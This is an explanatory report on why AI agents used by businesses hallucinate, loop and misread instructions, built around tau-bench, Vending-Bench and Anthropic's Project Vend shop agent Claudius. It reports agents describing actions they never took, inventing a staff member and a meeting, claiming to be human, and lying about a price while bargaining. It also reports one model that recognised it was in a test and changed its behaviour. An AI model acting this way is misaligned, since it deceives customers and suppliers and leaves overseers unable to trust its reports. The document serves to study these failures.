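# Hallucination, looping and misread instructions in AI agents used by businesses

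## How LLM agents work and what grounding means

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks the next action. Companies use these agents to answer customers, order stock and change database records. The agents sometimes make false statements, repeat an action that is not working, or act on one interpretation of an ambiguous instruction. A common explanation is that they lack grounding, meaning a reliable connection between their words and the situation they are in. However, the word has at least four senses, and an agent can be grounded in one sense but not another.

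### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a fictional shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a $54.04 water bottle for a refund.

The run starts with a prompt, the text that the software gives the model. Here the prompt contains the shop's returns policy, a description of each tool the agent may use, and Davis's opening message. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and the agent must get the customer's confirmation before starting a return.

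The model uses this text to produce either a message for the user or a tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A tool call is a structured request for software to do something, such as search, send an email or change a record. For the refund, a sensible first output is a request to look up Davis's order. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. The shop's code reads the request, queries the database and adds the result to the text. These results contain all the information the model has from the database.

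The software runs the model again on the longer text, which now includes the order record (one blue steel bottle, one litre, delivered). The model outputs a message asking Davis to confirm the return. Since the message contains no tool call, the loop stops and control passes to her. Bolin points out that a turn can end with a follow-up question, so clarification (asking the user what she meant before acting) needs no special machinery.

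Davis answers yes. The software appends her answer to everything that came before, and the model outputs a second tool call, whose arguments are the order number, the item number and the payment method for the refund. The shop's code changes the order's status to "return requested" and sends back a result. The model then writes a final message saying that the return is under way. The full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and results, is called the trace.

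The software ends the loop when the model's output contains no tool call, without checking that the refund went through. An agent that outputs "your refund is on its way" without having sent the second call therefore ends its turn exactly as a successful one does. An agent can also keep calling tools when it should stop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its kit for building agents, says that round trips and cost have no cap by default, but recommends that businesses set a budget.

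Everything in the run so far has to fit into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The window has a fixed size, and the prompt, tool descriptions, messages and tool results all take up space in it. One refund uses little of that space, but an agent that deals with customers for weeks will fill it, and its software then has to replace the older text with a summary. The summary can omit details, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. If Davis mentioned in her first message that she had cancelled one of her cards, the summary might leave that out, and the model would no longer have the information.

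The usual remedy is external memory, meaning files or databases outside the window. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts into every request. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), describes more elaborate stores, including streams of notes that the agent searches by recency and relevance, and database tables that keep exact figures. In searchable stores, a fact helps only if it is brought back into the window when the agent needs it.

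Prompts, tools, memory, step limits and checks make up the scaffolding (or "harness"), the software around the model. Developers can use it to block actions by forbidding certain tools, requiring a person's approval, or having code inspect each call before it takes effect. In the benchmark of Yao and colleagues, the code enforces some rules and leaves others to the policy text. For example, a refund to a payment method that is not in the customer's profile fails with the message "payment not found". In the benchmark's airline tasks, the free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, but the agent has to enter how many bags the passenger must pay for, and no check catches a wrong number.

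### Three errors on the refund task

A hallucination is a statement or action that treats something as fact when it is false or unsupported by what the model was given. The agent might tell Davis that the shop takes returns for 90 days, although the policy in its prompt gives no such period, or that her money is on its way when it has sent no tool call. It might also send the call with a card number that appears nowhere in her record. Arunkumar and colleagues call this last kind "hallucination in action" and note that once a model can change files or run code, its inventions become concrete failures rather than incorrect text. The section on support agents that invented company policy covers why models guess instead of leaving a gap.

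Every agent runs in a loop, but as the name of an error, "loop" means repeating the same or nearly the same action without progress towards the goal. In Davis's case, the shop's code returns "payment not found", the model outputs the same call again, and the code returns the same message, until the agent reaches a step limit or someone stops it. Retrying is sensible after a network failure, but it can't add a missing card to a customer's profile.

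An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something needed to carry it out correctly, and ambiguous when it allows several readings that lead to different actions. Davis, for example, also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or one exchange per order, so she cannot have both the return and the exchange. In the simulated customer's script, she prefers whichever saves more money, which is the return ($54.04, against $41.64 for the exchange). Without that preference, her request would be ambiguous, and an agent that carried out one option without asking would have used up her only chance on a guess, even though all its tool calls were correct.

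Yao and colleagues worked to remove gaps of this kind because their scoring needs exactly one right answer. They ran an agent more than 40 times on each shop task, inspected the tasks with low success rates and rewrote instructions until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. Real customers' requests don't go through this process. The scoring also compares only the final database and certain facts in the agent's messages with the right answer. An agent that returns the bottle without Davis's confirmation can therefore still get full marks, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

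### Four senses of grounding

The oldest of the four comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) wrote about the AI of the time, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shape. A person can interpret the symbols as being about horses or bank accounts, but that interpretation is in the person's head, and Harnad asks how it could be in the system. He compares the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains one unknown string with other unknown strings, so the search never reaches a meaning. Codebreakers manage something similar only because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks the machine's position matches a harder version of the task, learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary.

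Harnad's proposed solution is to tie the elementary symbols to the senses. A system would need analogues of what objects project onto its sensory surfaces, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and detectors for the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. It could then define further symbols by describing them in terms of the elementary ones. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) restates the question as how an AI system's outputs could have meaning independently of what people read into them. It also stresses that Harnad posed the problem only for symbolic AI, which doesn't include language models.

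Engineers mostly use "grounded" in a more modest sense, to mean that the documents supplied to the model support its answer. The standard technique for this is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and puts them into the context window before the model answers. If the agent tells Davis that she can make only one return per order, its answer is grounded in the policy text, even if the shop changed the rule last week and nobody updated the document.

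In a third sense, grounding means that the agent checks what it takes to be true against the current state of its environment. Arunkumar and colleagues formally describe an agent as a system that never sees the full state of its environment, only a partial observation of it. The agent acts on that observation and its memory. The action changes the environment, and feedback from the change enters the memory before the next action. In the refund example, the agent would look up the order again after the return call and find the status "return requested". ReAct, an early and influential design, follows this pattern by alternating written reasoning with actions and observations. According to the survey, this grounds the agent better than reasoning alone, but early mistakes can still lead it into unproductive loops.

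The fourth sense of grounding comes from the study of conversation and involves two parties. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as what speakers mutually know, believe and assume, and grounding as the process by which they add to it. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She responds with "have a car?", he says yeah, and then she answers no. They argue that although Alan has uttered a question, he has not asked it until Barbara understands him. People keep checking in this way until both believe that the hearer has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They also look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a fitting reply, rather than relying on the absence of complaint.

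The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example "She did it", which makes little sense until the listener knows who "she" is and what "it" was. Davis's instruction "send it back" depends on context in the same way. Clark and Brennan hold that speakers try to minimise the total work for both sides, so it is often efficient to say something incomplete and let the other person ask. On this account, underspecified instructions are normal speech, and they work because listeners ask when they need to.

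The invented 90-day return period is ungrounded in the second sense, because no document supports it. The message that money is on its way is not grounded in observation, because the agent sent it without making a call. The repeated refund call also lacks this grounding, because the agent doesn't take account of the error message in its context window. An agent that chooses between Davis's return and her exchange without asking her may have read the policy correctly and looked up every record, but it lacks common ground with her. Symbol grounding does not separate these errors, because it is a property of the whole system, on good runs and bad. Whether its absence explains the errors is disputed, and that dispute is better discussed with the cases of Luna and Mona, two agents that manage a store and a café.

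### Why small error rates matter over long tasks

Agents' tasks range from issuing a refund, which takes a handful of steps, to running a shop, which takes thousands. If each step independently has probability p of being right and any mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. At 99% per step, that is about 90% for ten steps and about 37% for a hundred.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that an agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s, where p is its accuracy per step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. That gain of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

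They offer the calculation as an illustration, then show that its assumptions fail. In their experiment, the model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn supplies one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

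Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To test whether earlier mistakes also contributed, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. This is probably because a language model continues the text before it, and a text full of mistakes most naturally continues with another mistake. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old history from the context window also reduced the effect.

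This effect cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. It affects what happens afterwards, which is what matters in most business tasks, since a single mistake can often be repaired. Suppose that the agent or its scaffolding catches nine errors in ten and repairs them in time. A harmful error then occurs in 0.1% of steps instead of 1%, and the chance of completing a hundred steps without one rises from 37% to about 90%. For example, a "Payment not found" message catches an error before any money has moved, so the agent can still look up the right card. The agent cannot restore a deleted record that has no copy.

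*LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, finds that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. This makes average reliability per step misleading. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and an agent never fails on 98 of them but fails half the time on each of the other two. Its average reliability per step is 99%, but it completes the task only one time in four.

Whole tasks differ in the same way. In a 2024 test by Yao and colleagues, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o handled about 61% of shop requests correctly on a single attempt. If every attempt had carried the same independent chance of success, the agent would have handled a request correctly eight times in a row about 2% of the time. It actually did so about 25% of the time, which means that it got some requests right nearly every time and repeatedly failed on others. A company that tests its agent on easy returns can see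 many successes and learn very little about an exchange that the agent gets wrong every time.

### What agents can do, and which failures recur

In late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a refund is a small job by comparison. In 2025 METR, a research organisation, found that the best models almost always completed tasks that took human experts under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took experts more than about four hours. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that METR attributed this growth mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors.

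Their July 2026 synthesis of 27 papers on 19 benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 is a useful guide to what still goes wrong. The three researchers listed every category of error that the papers named, more than sixty, and merged them into six clusters: faulty tool calls, plans that violate constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions under unclear or hostile instructions, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves. All three errors on the refund task appear in the synthesis. Models invented tool names, and they made up plausible values for missing details when they could have asked. Over long web tasks, they lost track of the goal and got stuck in repetition.

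Albayaydh and colleagues also report clear progress. Agents now reliably choose the right tool for a single request, and they are much better at short web tasks and well-specified programming tasks. Scaffolding aimed at a known weakness could help a great deal, though adding more scaffolding did not always help. On a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time, a later reasoning model about 10%, and the best combination of a model and external checking software about 65%.

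The synthesis is a narrative review that did not rerun any of the experiments, and many of its figures describe models that companies have since replaced. It also left out papers that reported only a score without analyzing errors. It is therefore good evidence that the same failures appear in tests by unconnected teams, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent now used by a company will commit them.

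## Vending-Bench: agents running a simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The models had to buy drinks and snacks, fill the machine, set prices and collect the money. Backlund and Petersson chose this job because each step is easy, so a failure would mostly reflect how well a model keeps a simple business going over months. Most of the models could do the work for a while. When they failed, the problem usually involved a delivery date.

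### The 2025 test

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them to ask what they sell. To order, it has to give the products and quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information from the web about the real companies. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive.

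A sub-agent does the physical work, standing in for a person or robot on site. It moves products from storage to the machine, collects cash, sets prices and lists what the machine holds. The main agent sends it written instructions and can ask it afterwards what it did. The main agent learns about the machine only from the sub-agent and from a morning notice of sales and new emails.

Vending-Bench uses a formula to simulate customer purchases. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the usual daily sales and how steeply sales fall as the price rises. Software then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products on offer. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning.

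The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history. It can save notes in a scratchpad, a table of labelled entries and a searchable database. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored its final net worth (cash plus unsold stock at purchase price). For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it for five hours through a chat interface.

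| Model | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 15 | 9 |
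| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 25 | 111 |

These models are now outdated, but the variation in their results is still instructive. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the human. In its best run, it tracked the stock and daily sales of each product and worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the human never noticed. But it also kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, so stock piled up. In its worst run, it sold nothing. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the $500 it began with.

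Net worth is also a poor measure of breakdown, because unsold stock keeps its full value and an agent that stops trading loses only the daily fee. The $476 figure is $500 less twelve of those fees. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold nothing in four of its five runs but averaged $572, more than GPT-4o, which sold at least 108 items in every run and averaged $335. The dates on which sales stopped are more useful. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

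### The delivery-date error

The typical failure begins when a supplier emails the agent to confirm an order and give an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent treats the goods as delivered, although they may not arrive until later in the day. It tells the sub-agent to restock the machine, but the sub-agent does not find the goods in storage and reports an error.

At this point the agent has lost nothing. As Backlund and Petersson note, a person would wait for the email announcing the goods, or check the storage again later. The agents instead settled on another cause, such as a system failure or a dishonest supplier, and spent their time pursuing it. In another Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new spot. Sales were actually poor because it had not worked out how to stock the machine.

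The agent makes two errors. The first, reading "expected on Tuesday" as "here on Tuesday morning", is minor. People make it too, and it is an easy mistake when the simulation gives a date without a time. The second, the invented cause, is more serious because everything the agent does next depends on it.

The agent had a tool for checking its storage, and using it on the first morning would have prevented the failed restock. But one check is not always enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods came, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The check was accurate at the time but went out of date when the goods arrived. Haiku emailed the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and its claim for $272.50 of undelivered products grew into a demand for $30,926.50.

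The best-known run is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest, which lasted about 18 simulated days. After the failed restock, the agent also mistakenly concluded that the run would end after ten days without sales, when the rule is ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for emergency contacts, emailed an executive team that didn't exist, and then announced that it was closing the business.

No tool could close the business, so the announcement was only an email and the simulation kept charging $2 a day. The charge was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent continued to believe it had closed and explained the charge as theft. It wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview with both researchers, Petersson recalls that they had programmed no way for the FBI to reply, and that the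 agent's messages then became more extreme.

Up to this point the agent's conduct makes some sense, since charging a closed business a daily fee would be improper. But when the software prompted it to continue, the agent answered that the business was dead and that only the police could deal with the matter. Soon afterwards it cited the laws of physics to argue that the business could not exist. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" for this shift from coherent but mistaken behaviour to incoherent looping and self-contradiction. By message 471 the agent was announcing its own silence, and the run continued to message 1,076. The agent's own tally of the supposed crime listed $24 stolen and $476 remaining, which was plenty to keep a vending business running.

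The worst-scoring o3-mini run started with the same delivery error and a similar search for someone to fix it. Later, the model stopped making tool calls and instead described them in ordinary sentences, writing that it was now advancing to the next day. Without a tool call, nothing happened and the clock did not advance. The software reminded the model to use its tools, the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, and this went on for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Each message was also a small hallucination because it reported an action the model had not requested. The section on agents that repeated the same action covers why such repetition reinforces itself.

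Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It once begged for any task at all and offered to search for cat videos. Around message 1,000 it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story, and had the character check its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed that an email it had already seen was dated after its attempt to restock, so the goods had arrived after all. It then told the sub-agent to fill the machine and made some sales.

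The agent had failed to compare two dates that were both available to it. Its odd switch to fiction may have helped by breaking the pattern of its earlier replies, but one run is not enough to tell. Backlund and Petersson say that derailed agents rarely recover, but they don't give a count.

### Whether full memory caused the breakdowns

One natural explanation is that the agents ran out of memory. Models often do worse on longer inputs, so the agents' work might have degraded as the 30,000-token window filled. Once it was full, each new message pushed out older text, possibly including something the agent needed, such as the fact that an order was still on its way.

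Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled with the day its sales stopped. If growing input alone caused the decline in performance, they argue, the decline should happen while the memory is filling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled on day 51 on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that input length cannot be the only explanation.

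The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, it is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and lowest net worth are also identical to the cent, and its mean and lowest unit sales are identical too. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to produce that, so the figures may come from a single run.

A correlation of 0.81 would not show that a full memory causes breakdowns either. An agent that sends many messages per simulated day reaches every stage of its run on an earlier date, including a full context window and any breakdown.

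Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, more than three weeks before its memory filled, so a full memory cannot explain its usual failure. Avoiding the delivery-date error also doesn't require a long memory, only a correct reading of an email a few days old. But five of the models stopped selling between two and fifteen days after their memory filled, roughly as expected if lost information did some of the harm.

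In a second experiment, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem, since a larger window keeps more of the agent's history. All three groups used their memory tools about equally, so the agents with smaller windows were not compensating by taking more notes.

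This result is evidence against forgetting as the cause, but it gives some support to the idea that long input hurts performance. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old history weakened the effect of a model's earlier mistakes on its later answers. The smaller window may have helped in a similar way, by dropping the agent's failed attempts sooner. The paper's abstract suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". That is fair if it means that more memory would not have prevented them, but the experiments don't show whether too much old text was part of the cause.

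Five runs per setting are enough to show that a failure happens, but too few to estimate how often with much precision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three out of five runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 15% to 95%. O3-mini did so in four out of five, which does not show that it was more reliable. An agent that broke down in one run out of ten would still have a 59% chance of completing five runs without a breakdown.

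*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that some of the variation between runs comes from the benchmark itself, because a language model writes the suppliers' emails and they differ every time. The evidence for the comparison with people is even weaker, since it comes from one person's single attempt. That person thought bankruptcy very unlikely however many times they repeated the task, but this was not tested. The delivery-date error is better supported than any of the rankings, because it appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

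### Waiting when there is no fee

Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting balance and the daily fee, again with GPT-4o mini. Starting with $100 cut sales sharply, because the agent had less time to place an order before the fees used up its cash. Sales were slightly higher with $2,500, but the runs varied too much to be sure the larger balance was the reason. With a daily fee of $5, every run ended before day 100.

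Removing the fee did not increase sales, though it should have made the task easier by giving the agents all the time they needed. The agents got stuck repeatedly skipping to the next day instead of ordering stock. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to the lack of pressure from a regular cost.

This kind of loop is hard to detect from a single step because every call succeeds without an error. Waiting a day is the right response to a late delivery. It becomes a mistake only when the agent keeps waiting with an empty machine and no order on the way.

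Much newer agents also spend a lot of time waiting, even when real money is involved. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one for over 40 hours at a stretch, and the group earned nothing. Inactivity can even look like success. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 test by Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, in which all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

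### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has replaced the original benchmark with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. A run lasts a simulated year but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. The agent's prompt includes this scoring rule.

The suppliers are less cooperative. Some quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. But agents have better tools for notes and reminders. The prompt also states that goods enter the storage inventory automatically when they arrive, which the agents that made the delivery-date error needed to know. The context window is also larger, at 69,000 tokens according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term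 Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark.

Scores have climbed quickly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The older Grok 4.3 had finished with $35. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from mid-November, reports a score of $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at $15,515. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads several general rankings of AI models, came twelfth with $9,628.

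According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times the best result so far. No person has played through the year to test this estimate.

The best models no longer seem to break down completely. Backlund told Latent Space that the early models "crashed out earlier" and that current ones "survive the full year all the time". Andon Labs adds that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in the 2025 paper became less active as its run went on.

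The published scores fit this account. If one run in five had collapsed to nothing, the margin of error beside a model's average would be at least a quarter of that average, even by the narrowest common definition. None of the top ten models on the September 2026 leaderboard has a margin that wide. GPT-6 Astra's is $1,074, or 7% of its average. This check would miss an agent that stopped selling in the eleventh month, because it would keep most of its earnings. The check also doesn't cover weaker models. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money, and its average alone does not show whether it broke down or just traded badly.

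Models that finish the year with a profit still make smaller errors. Andon Labs says "Models misremember prices all the time" but gives no rate. It had to account for these errors when looking for lies. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. It had asked its current supplier for that price without success. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

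Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the price up on purpose. A supplier reading the agent's email could not tell a lie from a mistake, but the remedies differ. Better notes would help an agent that has forgotten a price, but not one that knowingly uses a false price to bargain.

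Claude Fable 5.2 misread its situation in a different way. According to 新智元, it recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, including each product's reference price and usual sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it questioned whether its trading partners were real. It placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, and the agent's memory failures also contributed.

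Like the agent that wrote to the FBI, Fable 5.2 looked for a hidden cause behind ordinary business trouble. Fable 5.2 was largely right, however, since the benchmark's rules provide for dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But identifying the setbacks as artificial did not help it earn money, because it still needed to find another supplier after a simulated bankruptcy, just as it would after a real one.

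## Claudius: an agent running a real office shop

In spring 2025 Andon Labs moved its vending experiment from simulation to the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes roughly the first month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, and the customers were Anthropic staff. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop. Like the agents in Vending-Bench, it invented facts and acted on them. It also lost money because customers argued with it, a problem the simulation could not have shown.

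### The first month

Claudius's prompt told it that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices on the checkout and searched the web for suppliers. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesalers. The shop's full history would not have fitted into the context window, so Claudius had a note-taking tool in which it could keep balances and cash-flow projections.

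Customers wrote to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service, and asked it to order unusual things. Backlund told Latent Space that he and Petersson had instead expected the agent to compare snack sales and adjust its stock. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and tungsten cubes became an office joke. According to TIME, Claudius ordered about 40 of them and sold most at a loss. Over the month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

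Claudius lost money on the cubes because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. Although a low price is not in itself a false statement, an agent whose task is to make a profit implies that it can supply the goods for the price it quotes. Claudius could have checked the cost with its search tool, which it used well to find suppliers. It also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius answered only that it would keep the request in mind.

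Customers could pay through the payment app Venmo, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. An account name must be exact, so a plausible guess is useless. Claudius gave payment instructions directly to customers, and no software check, like the one on refunds in Yao and colleagues' benchmark, caught the error.

Claudius also lost money on discounts. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a complaint that one colleague had a discount code and another did not. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker profile of Anthropic, that employees made codes up and that one of them got 100% off.

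An employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius replied "You make an excellent point!" and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the agent's main difficulties, so the decision may have dropped out of the context window. But Claudius could still issue codes after the announcement, and each customer who wanted one could give it a new reason.

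### The events of 31 March and 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius claimed to have discussed restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Lewis-Kraus adds that it complained to Andon Labs' management about an employee's tone and claimed to have phoned the main office. Backlund replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company had no main office. Claudius also wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

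The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself. In a message quoted by TIME, Claudius wrote that it was at the vending machine in a navy blue blazer and a red tie, and would stay until 10:30. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry a parcel, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it worked out that the date was 1 April. Its notes now recorded a meeting, which had not happened either, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

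The invented meeting reconciled Claudius's claim to be human with everyone's objections, which ended that hallucination. The meeting was also a hazard because it was now in the notes, where a false entry can later be mistaken for a reliable record.

Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It notes that parts of the setup were deceptive and that Claudius had discovered some of them. For example, Anthropic had told Claudius it was using email when it was actually using Slack. This may have made other strange explanations seem more likely, but there is no evidence that it did.

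Three Anthropic researchers later offered a partial explanation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that further training refines one of them, the assistant. Because many of these characters are human, the model sometimes writes the assistant as a literal human. The paper compares Claudius with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

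This theory accounts for what Claudius said, since a human shopkeeper might well deliver an order in person, wearing a blazer. The prompt may have contributed to the claims by giving Claudius a name, a home office and the title of owner, although it also described Claudius as "a digital agent". But the theory does not explain why the claims began on 31 March or why they stopped a day later.

### Checking before answering

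Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, covers the project's next phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers, suppliers and orders, and it could always see what it had paid for the items in stock. It could check prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites with a browser, but it still had to go through a person to buy anything. It could also create payment links, which let it collect money before placing an order and meant that it did not have to write out an account name.

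Backlund also told Latent Space that a single agent had to jump between ten or so Slack conversations about different orders, so Andon Labs split it into parallel branches. Each branch handled one conversation, and the branches shared a little memory.

The shop did much better. It expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was instructing Claudius, in its prompt, to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer who asked for it. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

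The order of these steps matters because looking up the price first puts the supplier's actual price in the context window before the model writes its answer. Without a lookup, the model has to produce a price from its training and the conversation, much of which comes from a customer who wants a bargain. If Claudius quoted too low a price and checked only afterward, it would have to take the loss or disappoint the customer, and its record with discounts suggests it would take the loss.

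Claudius already had a search tool when it underpriced the tungsten cubes, but using it was optional. The new rule made searching a routine step, though the model could still fail to follow the rule because it was only an instruction in the prompt. Requiring a person to make each purchase was a firmer safeguard because Claudius had no way to pay.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rule. Anthropic changed the model, the prompt and the tools over the same months, without a clear division between the two phases, and it reports no comparison of the shop with and without the rule. Customers' behaviour also changed, as the staff were getting tired of pressing for discounts.

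### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and that no item could be priced at a margin below 50%.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more. On a $10 item, the shop loses $2 with a 20% discount but all $10 with a refund. Cash refused over a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

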